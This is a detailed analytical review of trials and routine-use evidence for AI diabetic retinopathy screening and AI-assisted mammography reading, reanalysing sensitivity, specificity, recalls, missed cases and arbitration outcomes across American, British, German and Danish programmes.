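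Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, a copy of a 2022 FDA summary, lists the software's three possible outputs: refer the patient to an eye care professional, rescreen in 12 months, or insufficient image quality. No eye specialist reviews a negative result, and the listed outputs do not include a score, so the clinic cannot distinguish a patient who fell just below the threshold from one the software wrongly cleared with high confidence.

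### The trial behind the authorisation

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx-DR on 900 adults with diabetes at ten American primary care practices. None had a previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and people with symptoms such as blurred vision could not take part. The practices' own staff took the retinal photographs after four hours of training. The manufacturer funded the trial, and Abràmoff was a director and shareholder. An outside contractor locked the software beforehand and kept the company from seeing the results until the trial ended.

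The comparison was demanding because the software had to match findings that its own four photographs might not show. Certified photographers took a second set of images with the pupils dilated. This set consisted of stereoscopic photographs, which covered more than twice as much of the retina as the software's images, and an optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan, which measures retinal thickness. Three experienced readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs, and the majority decided the grade.

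Of the 819 people with a result from both the software and the reading centre, 198 had more than mild retinopathy. The software flagged 173 of them. After a statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and its specificity 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). It produced a result for 96.1% of the people whom the reading centre could grade, though nearly a quarter needed eye drops first.

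Abràmoff and colleagues state that the system exceeded its endpoints of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. Both estimates were above those values, but the prespecified statistical test required evidence only that sensitivity was above 75% and specificity above 77.5%. The confidence interval for sensitivity starts at 81.8%, so the trial did not establish that sensitivity is above 85%.

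Another 73 people completed the procedures but could not be included in the accuracy figures. Almost half of them had a clouded lens or one that could not be graded, compared with a tenth of those included, so the results are less informative about people with cataracts. The software rejected the images of 33 of the 73, including 10 people who had more than mild retinopathy. A clinic will not miss such patients if it follows the instructions and refers or retests them. The other 40 had no complete reading-centre grade. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

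### How severe the missed cases were

The software missed 25 people, none of whom had retinopathy at level 43 or above. Of these, 24 had retinopathy at the lowest level that the trial counted as disease, which needs closer follow-up but not usually immediate treatment. The other had macular oedema that the readers could identify on the stereoscopic photographs. The software flagged all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy, the advanced form in which abnormal new blood vessels grow.

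OCT scans found swelling at the centre of the macula in 19 people, and the software cleared three of them. Expert readers using photographs recognised the swelling in only 6 of the 19, and also missed it in those three. Flat photographs can show exudates around a swollen macula but not its thickness, so a person grading the same four images would probably have missed some of these cases too.

The trial gives good evidence that most missed cases are mild, but weaker evidence that severe cases are very rarely missed. If software finds all 16 severe cases, its true miss rate for such cases could still be as high as 17% (the solution of (1 − p)¹⁶ = 0.05). The true rate is probably much lower, since advanced disease usually leaves many signs on the retina, but 16 people are too few to show that.

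### What happens to 1,000 patients

If 1,000 people had usable photographs and 100 of them had more than mild retinopathy, the trial's sensitivity and specificity would give the following results.

| Result | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer | 87 | 84 | 171 |
| Rescreen in 12 months | 13 | 816 | 829 |

About half of the people referred have the disease, compared with one in 64 of those told to come back in a year. In the trial, 73% of people with positive results had the disease. The share was higher because the researchers recruited extra people with poorly controlled blood sugar to obtain enough cases, which made the disease more common among participants.

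Where disease is rare, most referrals are false alarms. Kanagasingam, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care*, tested a different system on 193 Australian patients. Its specificity was about 92%, much the same as that of IDx-DR, but only two of the 17 patients it flagged (12%) had disease that needed referral.

The FDA was not greatly concerned about needless referrals because everyone with diabetes is supposed to have an annual eye examination anyway, according to its decision summary, copied in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*. Its reviewers regarded false negatives as the main risk, but accepted it because retinopathy progresses slowly, so later screens offer more chances to find it, and because patients should continue to see an eye specialist as usual.

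### When a yearly repeat helps

Some misses happen by chance, for example because the worker holds the camera slightly differently or a small haemorrhage falls just outside the frame. If every miss were due to chance, repeat screening would catch most of the people missed. Of the 13 people missed in the example, the software would miss fewer than two again the next year, and almost nobody three times in a row.

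To test how consistent IDx-DR was, the company had 24 people photographed ten times each by three operators with two cameras. The software gave the same result every time for 23 of them. The FDA summary presents this consistency as a strength, which it is, but it also means that photographing a patient again would seldom correct a wrong result.

A similar test of a later system, AEYE-DS, seems to have found a miss of this kind. Twenty-two people, nine with disease, were each examined 12 times in quick succession. The counts in the FDA summary, which Innolitics also reproduces, are consistent with the software being right every time about 21 people and clearing the remaining person, who had disease, in 8 of 12 examinations. At that rate, three separate screens would all miss this person about 30% of the time, whereas the system's average miss rate of 7% would suggest a chance of less than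 one in 1,000.

Repeat photographs taken on the same day do not show how the disease progresses. After a year or two, an eye with a few faint signs may have many, and IDx-DR detected everyone with retinopathy at level 43 or above. Yearly screening is therefore a reasonable safeguard against the most common kind of miss, early retinopathy that gets worse slowly. It offers little protection against disease that can threaten sight without becoming more obvious to the software, such as macular swelling with no exudates nearby.

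The FDA's other safeguard, the usual visit to an eye specialist, is weakest for the people the software is meant to help. Abràmoff and colleagues justify autonomous screening by noting that fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended. These visits cannot correct a false negative for people who skip them. An official-looking negative result might also persuade some people who do attend to stop. According to *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, the main American measure of healthcare quality now accepts the autonomous test as the patient's diabetic eye examination, so the clinic has less reason to press for another.

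### Later systems

The FDA cleared a second autonomous system, EyeArt, in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022. In April 2024, AEYE-DS became the first autonomous system cleared for use with a handheld camera, as Healio's *FDA clears fully autonomous AI for portable diabetic retinopathy screening* (2024) reported. The newest is iPredict-DR, which the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists as cleared on 2 July 2026.

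The table compares the main trials. The EyeArt figures come from *Pivotal Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System* (2021), and the AEYE-DS figures come from *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026).

| | IDx-DR | EyeArt | AEYE-DS, desktop camera | AEYE-DS, handheld camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the study | 900 | 893 | 531 | 365 |
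| Unit of the accuracy figures | People | Eyes | People | People |
| Sensitivity | 87.2% | 95.5% | 93.0% | 93% |
| Specificity | 90.7% | 85.0% | 91.4% | 89% |
| Usable images, with eye drops if needed | 96.1% | 97.4% | 99.1% | 99% |
| Usable images without eye drops | About 76% | 87.4% | 88% | 90% |

EyeArt was more sensitive but raised more false alarms, which is what a lower threshold for flagging disease would produce. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because the EyeArt trial counted eyes rather than patients. A false flag on either eye can lead to a referral, so the share of healthy people referred would probably be higher than the 15% of healthy eyes that EyeArt flagged.

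AEYE-DS needs only one photograph per eye, and Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, most of whom work for its manufacturer, present it as more accurate than IDx-DR. That may be true, but AEYE-DS missed 4 of 57 people with disease on the desktop camera and IDx-DR missed 25 of 198, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AEYE-DS trial did have a higher threshold for success. The company had to show that sensitivity was above 82%, and the lower end of its confidence interval was 83.3%. The IDx-DR result would have narrowly failed the same test. Like IDx-DR, AEYE-DS detected everyone at level 43 or above.

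Dvey-Aharon and colleagues describe three studies "in over 1,200 patients", but the 317 people in one study had already taken part in another, so there were only about 900 different people. Including the same person twice does no harm when comparing two cameras, but it adds little information about rare misses because the second photograph shows the same retina.

Digital Diagnostics, the manufacturer of IDx-DR, also used stored photographs of 850 people from the 2018 trial to test a software update that replaced the part that checks image quality. Sensitivity was 87.7%, compared with 87.4% for the old version, and the new version gave results for slightly fewer people. Such a test can quickly reveal a general loss of accuracy, but not a failure on types of eye absent from the original trial.

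### Do more people get examined?

*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial, ACCESS, of whether on-the-spot testing reaches people who would otherwise go without. Accuracy trials do not measure this. ACCESS enrolled 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes who had not had an eye examination in the previous six months. One group had an autonomous AI test during a visit to the diabetes clinic. The other was referred to an eye care provider and told why the examination mattered.

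All 81 people in the AI group completed an examination, while 18 of 82 (22%) in the referral group did so within six months. Full completion in the AI group is unsurprising, since participants were already in the clinic and had agreed to take part. The referral group's result is more informative because most families did not go even though they had received more encouragement than usual.

The software flagged 25 people in the AI group, and 16 of them (64%) then saw an eye care provider. Wolf and colleagues compare this with the 22% in the referral group, but the flagged people had just learned that they might have eye disease, while those in the referral group had received no result.

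A retina specialist who reviewed the photographs put the software's sensitivity at 100% and its specificity at 78.9%, which implies that about 10 of the 25 people flagged had disease and 15 did not. If disease was equally common in the referral group, about 10 people there had it too, and the eye examinations in that group found none of them. These possible missed cases are a stronger argument for the software than the completion rate, though the estimate rests on small numbers and one specialist's opinion.

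The trial used software that the FDA has not cleared for anyone under 22, and some of the researchers had ties to the manufacturer. The trial also had no group whose photographs were taken in the clinic and sent to human graders. Wolf and colleagues considered this comparison but left it for future studies. Without it, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the AI and how much from taking the photographs in the clinic.

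*The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes RAIDERS, a trial in Rwanda in which AI flagged 275 of 827 patients. The researchers randomised those 275 either to learn the AI's result immediately or to wait for human grading before receiving advice about referral. In the first group, 51.5% went for further care, compared with 39.6% in the second. The difference was only just statistically significant, but it suggests that giving patients an immediate answer makes them more likely to go for further care. A human grader who replied within minutes might achieve the same effect.

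### The argument from absent care

The main argument for autonomous screening is that it can examine people who would otherwise not be screened. Removing the second radiologist from a mammography programme takes away a check that women now have, whereas a person with diabetes who never sees an eye specialist has no such check. For that person, software that misses 13% of disease is far better than no screening.

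This is a good argument, but the benefit depends on what happens after the test. Suppose half of the 100 people with disease in the earlier example would otherwise have had no eye examination. If all 50 took the software's test, it would flag about 44. At the follow-up rate in ACCESS, 28 of them would reach a specialist. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* reports a lower rate in an American cohort, where only 35.5% of patients had a follow-up visit within three months of AI-assisted screening. At that rate, about 15 of the 44 would be seen. Either figure is a real gain over none, but much smaller than a sensitivity of 87% suggests.

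For the other 50, who would have seen a specialist anyway, the software does replace the specialist, but it may not be worse. In *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, 521 people from the EyeArt trial also had an ordinary dilated-eye examination by an ophthalmologist. *Artificial intelligence-driven transformations in diabetes care* reports that EyeArt detected 96% of more than mild retinopathy and the ophthalmologists 27%, though the ophthalmologists raised far fewer false alarms. Almost all the diseased eyes had moderate retinopathy, and the standard of comparison was a set of photographs, which suits software built to read photographs. The result does not show that ophthalmologists miss three-quarters of the disease that needs treatment, but it makes it hard to claim that the usual American examination is much safer.

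The argument also depends on the software working as well where care is scarce as it did in the trials. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* tested a different product at a community health centre in India. The software detected 78.9% of referable retinopathy but only 9 of 34 eyes with macular oedema. Human graders judged 50 eyes impossible to grade, many because of cataracts, but the software issued a result for 46 of them. A patient whose eyes cannot be graded would be better off with a referral and no result than with a false all-clear.

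The argument has barely been tested in the United States so far. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues put the first two autonomous systems' share of American screenings at less than 0.1%, several years after their authorisation. They blame the time these systems take and the need for eye drops, problems that their own product is meant to solve. A lack of doctors is also only part of the problem. Bonavitacola (2026), in *AAO 2026*, reports a talk in which the ophthalmologist Grayson Armstrong noted that gaps in care persist even in Boston.

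### Where human graders already read the photographs

*Artificial Intelligence Software for Diabetic Eye Screening* credits nationwide photographic screening with ending retinopathy's position as the leading cause of certified blindness in the United Kingdom. Such a programme already has patients, cameras and human readers, so installing software would replace a reader but would not in itself bring in new patients.

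The 13 missed cases in the example need to be compared with the number that trained graders would miss on the same photographs, but neither the IDx-DR trial nor ACCESS made that comparison. Evidence from within the screening programmes is more useful. According to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, EyeArt detected 95.7% of referable retinopathy in 30,405 English screening episodes. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, a Danish paper, points out that there is no agreed standard for what would be good enough. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* notes that most studies of retinal AI measure accuracy rather than patient outcomes.

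The English programme's rules could also make a repeated miss more harmful, because a patient whose diseased eye was cleared twice by software would move from yearly to two-yearly photographs. However, the programme rechecks a sample of the photographs read as normal, which gives it a chance to find what its first readers miss. The American design has no such recheck, though a programme that adopted the software could keep its own.

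False alarms are easier to handle in an organised programme. In an American clinic, each of the 84 needless referrals means an appointment with an eye specialist. An English programme could send all 171 flagged sets of photographs to its graders, who would dismiss many of the false alarms without calling the patient back. It could therefore use a lower threshold than an American clinic, but it would still miss patients with disease whose photographs scored far below that threshold, because its graders would not see them.

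## Programmes that already use AI readers

A programme that adopts AI uses it for everyone who attends, so it soon covers more people than most trials, which stop recruiting once they have enough patients. Ordinary staff read the images on whatever machines the clinics own. PRAIM, a study of routine breast screening in Germany, included more than four times as many women as the MASAI trial.

Fair comparisons are difficult to find. Most programmes compare the months after introducing AI with the months before, when the women screened, the staff and the time since the last screen may have been different. If radiologists can choose when to use the AI, they may use it for the easier images. Early reports also come out before most interval cancers have appeared.

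In Stockholm, Germany and the Danish Capital Region, at least one person still reads every mammogram. In Scottish diabetic eye screening, about half of the images that the software grades need no human review.

### Stockholm after the trial

Capio Sankt Göran Hospital, which ran the ScreenTrustCAD trial, replaced one of its two radiologists with Lunit's software in June 2023. The remaining radiologist reads every mammogram without seeing the AI's result. AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings* (2024) gives the first results, which the radiologist Karin Dembrower presented at a conference. The bottom row of the table shows the number of cancers divided by the number of women screened.

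| | Two radiologists | One radiologist and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 16,217 | 26,629 |
| Women flagged | 7.4% | 8.7% |
| Women recalled | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| Cancers found | 93 | 154 |
| Cancers per 1,000, as presented | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| Cancers per 1,000, from the counts | 5.7 | 5.8 |

The two detection rates for the period before AI do not match. The presentation also put the share of flagged women who had cancer at 7.7% before AI and 6.7% after. The earlier share fits the counts, since 7.7% of the 7.4% flagged is 5.7 per 1,000, so detection may not have changed. Lunit advertises a 15% increase, which matches the presented rates. With only 93 cancers in the earlier period, even a true increase of 15% would be hard to tell from chance.

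The other figures are close to what the trial predicted. In ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists flagged 7.4% of women, while the first radiologist and the AI flagged 8.9%. Recalls have stayed low so far, which was uncertain because the arbitrators now know that only one person has read the images. For every 1,000 women, 13 more go to a consensus meeting and 3 fewer come back for tests.

Overall reading time fell by 36% rather than by half, probably because the extra consensus cases used up some of the time saved. The five-to-six-week wait for a result disappeared. In a later account, from January 2026, Nicholls reports a 26% fall in recalls and a 12.2% rise in detection, but does not give the number of women or cancers on which these figures are based.

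Fewer recalls are good for women only if the arbitrators are dismissing false alarms and not cancers. The interval cancer rate would help to show whether they are. Dembrower expected that rate by June 2025, but Nicholls' account does not include it.

### Germany's safety net

In PRAIM, the AI assisted radiologists but did not replace any of them. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women aged 50 to 69, screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists independently read every mammogram, with consensus meetings as in Norway.

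The software, Vara MG, tagged the least suspicious examinations, about 60% of the total, as "normal". It applied a "safety net" to the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist first read these images without help. If the radiologist judged them normal, an alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to confirm or change the assessment. The software did neither for the examinations in between.

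#### How radiologists chose when to use it

Radiologists chose for each examination whether to open it in the AI viewer or in their usual software. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 examinations for which at least one of the two readers used the AI viewer. Both readers used it for 107,769 of these.

This freedom biased the comparison. The "normal" tags appeared in the list of waiting examinations, and some radiologists read the tagged ones in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They did so because the AI viewer could not at first enlarge all four images at once, and because consensus meetings were easier when everyone had used the same software. The AI group therefore contained more easy examinations. The AI had tagged 59.4% of them as normal, compared with 53.3% in the control group.

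Eisemann and colleagues changed their analysis plan to correct for this. They estimated how likely each examination was to be in the AI group, based on who read it and whether it was tagged "normal". They then gave the most weight to examinations that could easily have gone to either group and the least to those almost certain to go to one.

| | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
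| Cancers per 1,000, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers per 1,000, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% |
| Recalls per 1,000, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Recalls per 1,000, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

The adjustment more than doubles the gain in detection and turns a 16% rise in recalls into a slight fall. The larger gain in detection makes sense because the AI group had more easy examinations and so fewer cancers to find. But easy examinations should also have lowered the AI group's recall rate, so they can't explain the change in recalls. The most likely explanation is that the radiologists who used the AI most recall more women with or without it.

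The confidence interval for the adjusted detection gain, 5.7% to 30.8%, assumes that the adjustment removed all the bias, which it may not have. The adjustment treats all examinations without a "normal" tag alike, but the AI rated 3.7% of these as highly suspicious in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group. The AI group may therefore have had more cancers among its harder examinations, unless adjusting for the readers also removed that difference. The researchers also ran a placebo analysis, which should find no effect if the method works. The difference was 0.8%, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a bias of several percentage points remains possible.

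#### What the safety net caught

The alerts give more direct evidence that the AI helped. In the AI group:

- The AI rated 3,959 examinations as highly suspicious.
- The alert appeared for 2,233 of them, because the radiologist had judged the images normal.
- Radiologists changed their verdict in 1,077 cases.
- Consensus meetings recalled 541 of these women, and 204 had cancer.

These 204 cancers were 12% of the cancers found in the AI group, about the share a second human reader contributes. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would have missed them without the AI. That claim is probably too strong, since each examination had another reader who might have flagged it. In more than half of the AI group, that reader worked without the AI.

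More than one in three recalls that followed an alert led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about one in seven recalls in the whole AI group. The alert threshold was very high, so radiologists saw an alert for fewer than one woman in a hundred.

Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts. Nobody knows yet how many of those women had cancer, because the study followed some women for as few as 200 days. Eisemann and colleagues plan to look at these cases again after two to three years.

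After adjustment, ductal carcinoma in situ accounted for more than half of the total gain in detection, rising from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Detection of invasive cancers rose by 7.8%, which was not statistically significant. Detection of the fastest-growing invasive cancers (grade III) fell by 29%, but the confidence interval nearly reaches zero, and this was one of many subgroup comparisons.

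#### Cancers with a "normal" tag

The AI also tagged some cancers as normal. Radiologists found 20 of these among 154,891 tagged examinations in the AI group (one in 7,700) and 25 among 107,164 in the control group (one in 4,300). The tag may have made radiologists in the AI group less alert, since they would have found 36 cancers at the control group's rate.

The gap has other possible explanations. A radiologist who noticed something odd in a tagged examination might have moved it to the usual software, which would have put the cancer in the control group. Chance alone could also produce a gap of this size about one time in 20. Radiologists recalled slightly more women with tagged examinations in the AI group (12 per 1,000) than in the control group (11 per 1,000), which does not suggest that they were accepting the tags without looking.

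Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, readings would have fallen by 56.7%, while the gain in detection would have dropped only from 17.6% to 16.7%. This estimate counts as missed only the cancers that radiologists found despite the tag. If the tag made radiologists less alert, the true loss compared with ordinary double reading would be larger.

The software was updated ten times during the study. Three of the updates changed the AI models, so the results are an average over several versions. Some of the researchers work for the software's manufacturer. According to Vara's *PRAIM*, 40% of Germany's screening centres now use the company's AI.

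### Single reading in the Danish Capital Region

The Danish Capital Region began using the AI system Transpara in November 2021 to decide which mammograms need two radiologists. One senior radiologist reads those with a low Transpara score, and two read the rest with the AI's help. A low score meant 5 or less at first, and 7 or less from May 2022.

The programme had considered using the AI without human readers. Vejborg (2026), who heads the programme, describes the preparatory work in *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening*. On 114,421 stored examinations, AI alone could match the radiologists' sensitivity only by producing 5,825 false positives, compared with their 2,107. In the system the region adopted, a radiologist always decides whether to recall, even when the AI gives its highest score.

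*Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, by Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, compares the 11 months after a screening programme introduced AI with about a year before.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 60,751 | 58,246 |
| Women recalled | 3.09% | 2.46% |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 1,452 | 950 |
| Cancers found | 423 | 480 |
| Cancers per 1,000 women | 7.0 | 8.2 |
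| Share of cancers that were invasive | 84.9% | 79.6% |
| Median time since the last screen | 845 days | 993 days |

Readings fell by 33.5%. Unlike that figure, the other improvements depend on the comparison between the two periods, and there are reasons to doubt that the AI caused all of them.

Women in the AI period had waited about five months longer since their last screen, which gave cancers more time to grow large enough to see. Both the interval and the detection rate were 18% higher than before AI. Vejborg tries to separate this effect from that of AI by comparing women with similar intervals. Among those who had waited between 2.33 and 2.66 years, detection was 0.64% before AI and 0.96% with it, a statistically significant difference. However, only about a quarter of the women in the AI period had waited that short a time, and this group may have included more women who had already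 had breast cancer, because the programme was giving them priority.

The fall in recalls also looks smaller over a longer period. Vejborg gives the region's recall rate in the 2018–2020 screening round as 2.5%. It rose to 3.09% in the year before the AI was introduced, then fell to 2.46%. The AI may have caused that fall, but the rate may simply have been unusually high the year before.

Vejborg estimates that one recall visit takes as much time as 30 to 50 readings. The 38,977 readings saved would then equal 780 to 1,300 visits, so recalls would have to rise by at least 1.3 percentage points to use up the time saved. Recalls in the Danish programme fell instead.

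By the end of 2022, the single readers had read 53,438 mammograms that the AI had scored as low-risk, recalled 215 women and found 14 cancers. All 14 were new or had changed since the previous examination. The radiologists had the earlier mammograms for comparison, but the AI did not. This suggests a specific weakness in that version of the software. Systems that also use earlier images, as Vara's does when they are available, might not share it.

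### Scotland's automated first grader

Scotland's retinal screening programme has gone further than any of these breast programmes. It has used automated grading since 2012, according to *Target Product Profile for a Machine Learning–Automated Retinal Imaging Analysis Software*. The programme takes one photograph of each eye, and software called iGradingM checks it for any sign of retinopathy. Human graders see the images that the software flags or cannot grade. In 2018, half of the images the software graded needed no further human review.

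The software flags 90.5% of images that show referable disease or are too poor to grade, so it would wrongly clear 95 of every 1,000 such images. It clears 67.4% of all other images. It cannot process photographs centred on the optic disc, which the other British programmes also take, so it has not spread beyond Scotland.

*Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026), a review for the UK National Screening Committee, concluded that iGradingM is less sensitive than human graders for retinopathy of any severity. Many of the cases it misses may be mild and show up at a later screen, as in the 2018 American trial. The review, which covered research published since 2020, found no study that measured the effect of any automated grading system on patients' vision. Scotland has used automated grading for 14 years, so it ought to be a good place to measure that effect.

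### Eight systems on the same London photographs

England's retinal screening programme still relies on human graders, but it has provided the best comparison of newer systems. In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues ran eight commercial products on 1.2 million photographs from all consecutive screening visits in North East London in 2021 and 2022, about 200,000 visits. The software did not affect any patient's care, so the study measured its accuracy on real screening patients but not the effects of using it.

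The researchers compared each product's results with the final human grade. A positive result meant the software had found disease or could not assess the images, so a person would have to look at them.

| System | Referable disease flagged | Proliferative disease flagged | People without retinopathy flagged | Visits needing a human grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 99.5% | 61.4% | 73.5% |
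| EyeArt | 98.2% | 99.4% | 26.4% | 48.5% |
| EyeCheckup | 95.8% | 97.5% | 50.6% | 64.9% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 95.8% | 13.2% | 34.1% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 98.7% | 38.9% | 49.8% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 28.3% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 96.8% | 4.3% | 22.8% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 97.7% | 18.2% | 32.7% |

Some of these differences come from the choice of threshold, but the products also differ in quality. EyeArt caught almost as much disease as NEC with fewer than half the false alarms, and DRISTi caught less disease than OphtAI with more false alarms.

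Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that systems that match human graders on more advanced disease could reduce human grading by up to 80%. The largest reduction in their data was 77%, with MONA, which missed 16% of referable disease. The UK National Screening Committee's review judged three systems, NEC, EyeArt and EyeCheckup, to be as sensitive as people for referable disease. These three would send 48% to 74% of visits to a person.

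#### Severe cases

Most of the missed cases were mild retinopathy with signs of damage at the macula, which made up three-quarters of referable cases. The systems' sensitivity for this group ranged from 79.5% to 98.3%. For the next stage, moderate to severe retinopathy without abnormal new vessels, every system's sensitivity was at least 96.7%.

Rudnicka and colleagues state that all eight systems did at least as well on proliferative disease as the primary human graders, who marked 95.8% of cases as referable. But primary graders pass images to a colleague if they see any retinopathy, and they saw some in 98.4% of cases. Only NEC, EyeArt and DRISTi did at least as well against that figure, which matches what the software had to do.

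Both figures for human graders are probably too high, because second graders rechecked only 10% of the images that a primary grader had called normal. Most of the diseased eyes that primary graders missed were therefore recorded as healthy.

Few of the missed cases needed urgent treatment. Among 18,887 referable cases in people with good eyesight, each system cleared between 5 and 24 that the programme had referred urgently to a hospital. England's programme screens about 11 times as many people each year as the study covered, so at the same rate, a system used nationally would clear between about 55 and 260 urgent cases a year. Primary graders would miss some of these too, but the study does not give a comparable count.

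#### Ethnic groups, age and unusable photographs

The sample was large enough to compare ethnic groups. South Asian patients made 39% of the visits, White patients 32% and Black patients 17%. For the more advanced stages, each system's sensitivity usually varied by less than two percentage points between groups.

The differences were larger for referable disease as a whole. DRISTi flagged 91.0% of cases in White patients but 83.9% in Black patients. Among patients without referable disease, it flagged 54.4% of White patients and 37.8% of Black patients. A higher threshold for Black patients would also produce this pattern, so a separate threshold might correct part of the difference. EyeArt's sensitivity was almost equal in the two groups, but it gave more false alarms for Black patients, at 48.1% compared with 35.8% for White patients.

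Age mattered more for some products. MONA flagged 90.2% of referable disease in people under 30 and 76.2% in those aged 75 or over. Human graders also do worse with older patients, whose cataracts and small pupils make photographs less clear.

The published counts imply that human graders judged the photographs from about 5,600 visits, or 2.8%, to be unusable. A safe system would send all of these patients for a human check. EyeArt flagged about 95% of them, but MONA flagged about 37%. The software may read some photographs that people cannot, but without a recheck, MONA would have given the other 63% a normal result based on images in which a trained grader could not rule out disease.

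The eight products may also be better than average. The researchers invited 25 manufacturers, and those that expected poor results had a reason to decline. Google and Digital Diagnostics, the maker of IDx-DR, were among the 17 that did not take part.

### The decision in Britain

In May 2026, the UK National Screening Committee, which advises the British governments, confirmed that it did not recommend automated grading for the diabetic eye programme (*UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence*, 2026). It also opened a consultation on the new evidence, which closed on 3 August.

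According to the review behind the consultation, some systems are sensitive enough, but the main problem is that nobody has tested the whole pathway. The review found no study comparing the final grades from an all-human pathway with those from one in which software did the first grading and people did the second grading and arbitration. Such a test matters because second graders would receive many more healthy eyes than they do now, and might start to dismiss the software's flags. The review also found no British cost study published since 2020.

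The review recommends trying the better systems in working clinics, either to replace the primary grader or to filter the images that grader sees. In both designs, people would recheck a sample of the images the software had cleared. The review suggests making that sample larger than the present 10%, at least for a time.

### Comparison with the trials

Like the trials, the breast programmes found more cancers with AI. MASAI found 29% more, PRAIM 17.6% more and the Danish programme 18% more, while the Stockholm hospital's figures range from almost no change to a 15% increase. Only MASAI assigned participants to groups at random.

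The results also agree on how many cancers a person finds in mammograms that the AI considers low-risk.

| Programme or trial | Low-risk examinations | Cancers that readers found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish Capital Region | 53,438 | 14 | 1 in 3,800 |
| PRAIM, without AI support | 107,164 | 25 | 1 in 4,300 |
| MASAI, scores of 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | 1 in 5,100 |
| PRAIM, with AI support | 154,891 | 20 | 1 in 7,700 |

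These figures come from different software, thresholds and countries, but differ only by a factor of two. A programme that left such mammograms unread could expect to miss about one cancer for every 4,000 to 8,000 of them, in addition to those its readers already miss.

In situ cancers made up 30% of the additional cancers found with AI in MASAI (23 of 76), about 60% in Germany's PRAIM study and about half in Denmark. Routine use may therefore carry a higher risk of overdiagnosis than MASAI suggests. The German and Danish comparisons are weaker, but the two programmes used different software and both found a larger share of in situ cancers with AI.

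Recalls rose slightly in MASAI, stayed level in PRAIM after adjustment, and fell in Stockholm and Denmark. The instructions given to readers probably affect recalls as much as the software does. MASAI's radiologists were told to recall almost everyone in the top 1% of scores, whereas Danish radiologists had no such rule.

None of the reports from the three breast programmes includes a count of interval cancers, so there is no result from routine use to compare with MASAI's. Vejborg still listed counting them as the next step in February 2026, more than three years after the last screens in the Danish comparison.

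In eye screening, the London records confirm the 2018 trial's finding that most missed disease is mild. The trial had only 16 people with proliferative retinopathy, too few to reveal that AI systems sometimes miss it. Every system missed some of the 1,978 cases in London, from about 10 with NEC to about 83 with OphtAI. Some of these patients had already been treated and had stable disease, so clearing them would have been less dangerous than the counts suggest.

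## How radiologists act on what the AI flags

When only the AI flags a cancer, the cancer is found only if arbitrators agree to recall the woman. The simulations on stored mammograms relied on guesses about how often this would happen. A cancer can also be missed if a radiologist sees the AI's result before deciding and drops a correct suspicion because the AI marked nothing.

### Real arbitrators in two London services

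Warren and colleagues analysed stored mammograms from 45,602 women at two London services. For each woman, they compared a pathway using her two original human readers with one using the first of those readers and the Google AI system that Kelly and colleagues had tested. Whenever a pathway would have sent her images to arbitration under that service's normal rules, a pair of NHS readers arbitrated them afresh. Twenty-two readers completed 8,732 arbitrations. They saw the images, any mammogram from the previous screening round and the earlier verdicts, but did not know what had happened to the woman.

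Over 39 months of follow-up, sensitivity was 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% with two human readers, and specificity was 96.8% with the AI and 96.5% with two human readers. The AI pathway was non-inferior on both measures and not clearly better on either. Arbitrations rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. They rose by 142% at the service that arbitrates only disagreements and by 22% at the one that arbitrates every flag, which already had far more arbitrations.

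The published percentages correspond to these numbers of cancers.

| Cancers | Flagged by two humans | Still recalled after arbitration | Flagged by one human or the AI | Still recalled after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at screening (352) | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Interval (136) | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| Next-round (235) | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| All (723) | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |

During arbitration, the AI pathway's lead fell from 70 cancers to 9, and the share of interval cancers it flagged fell from 32.4% to 8.8%.

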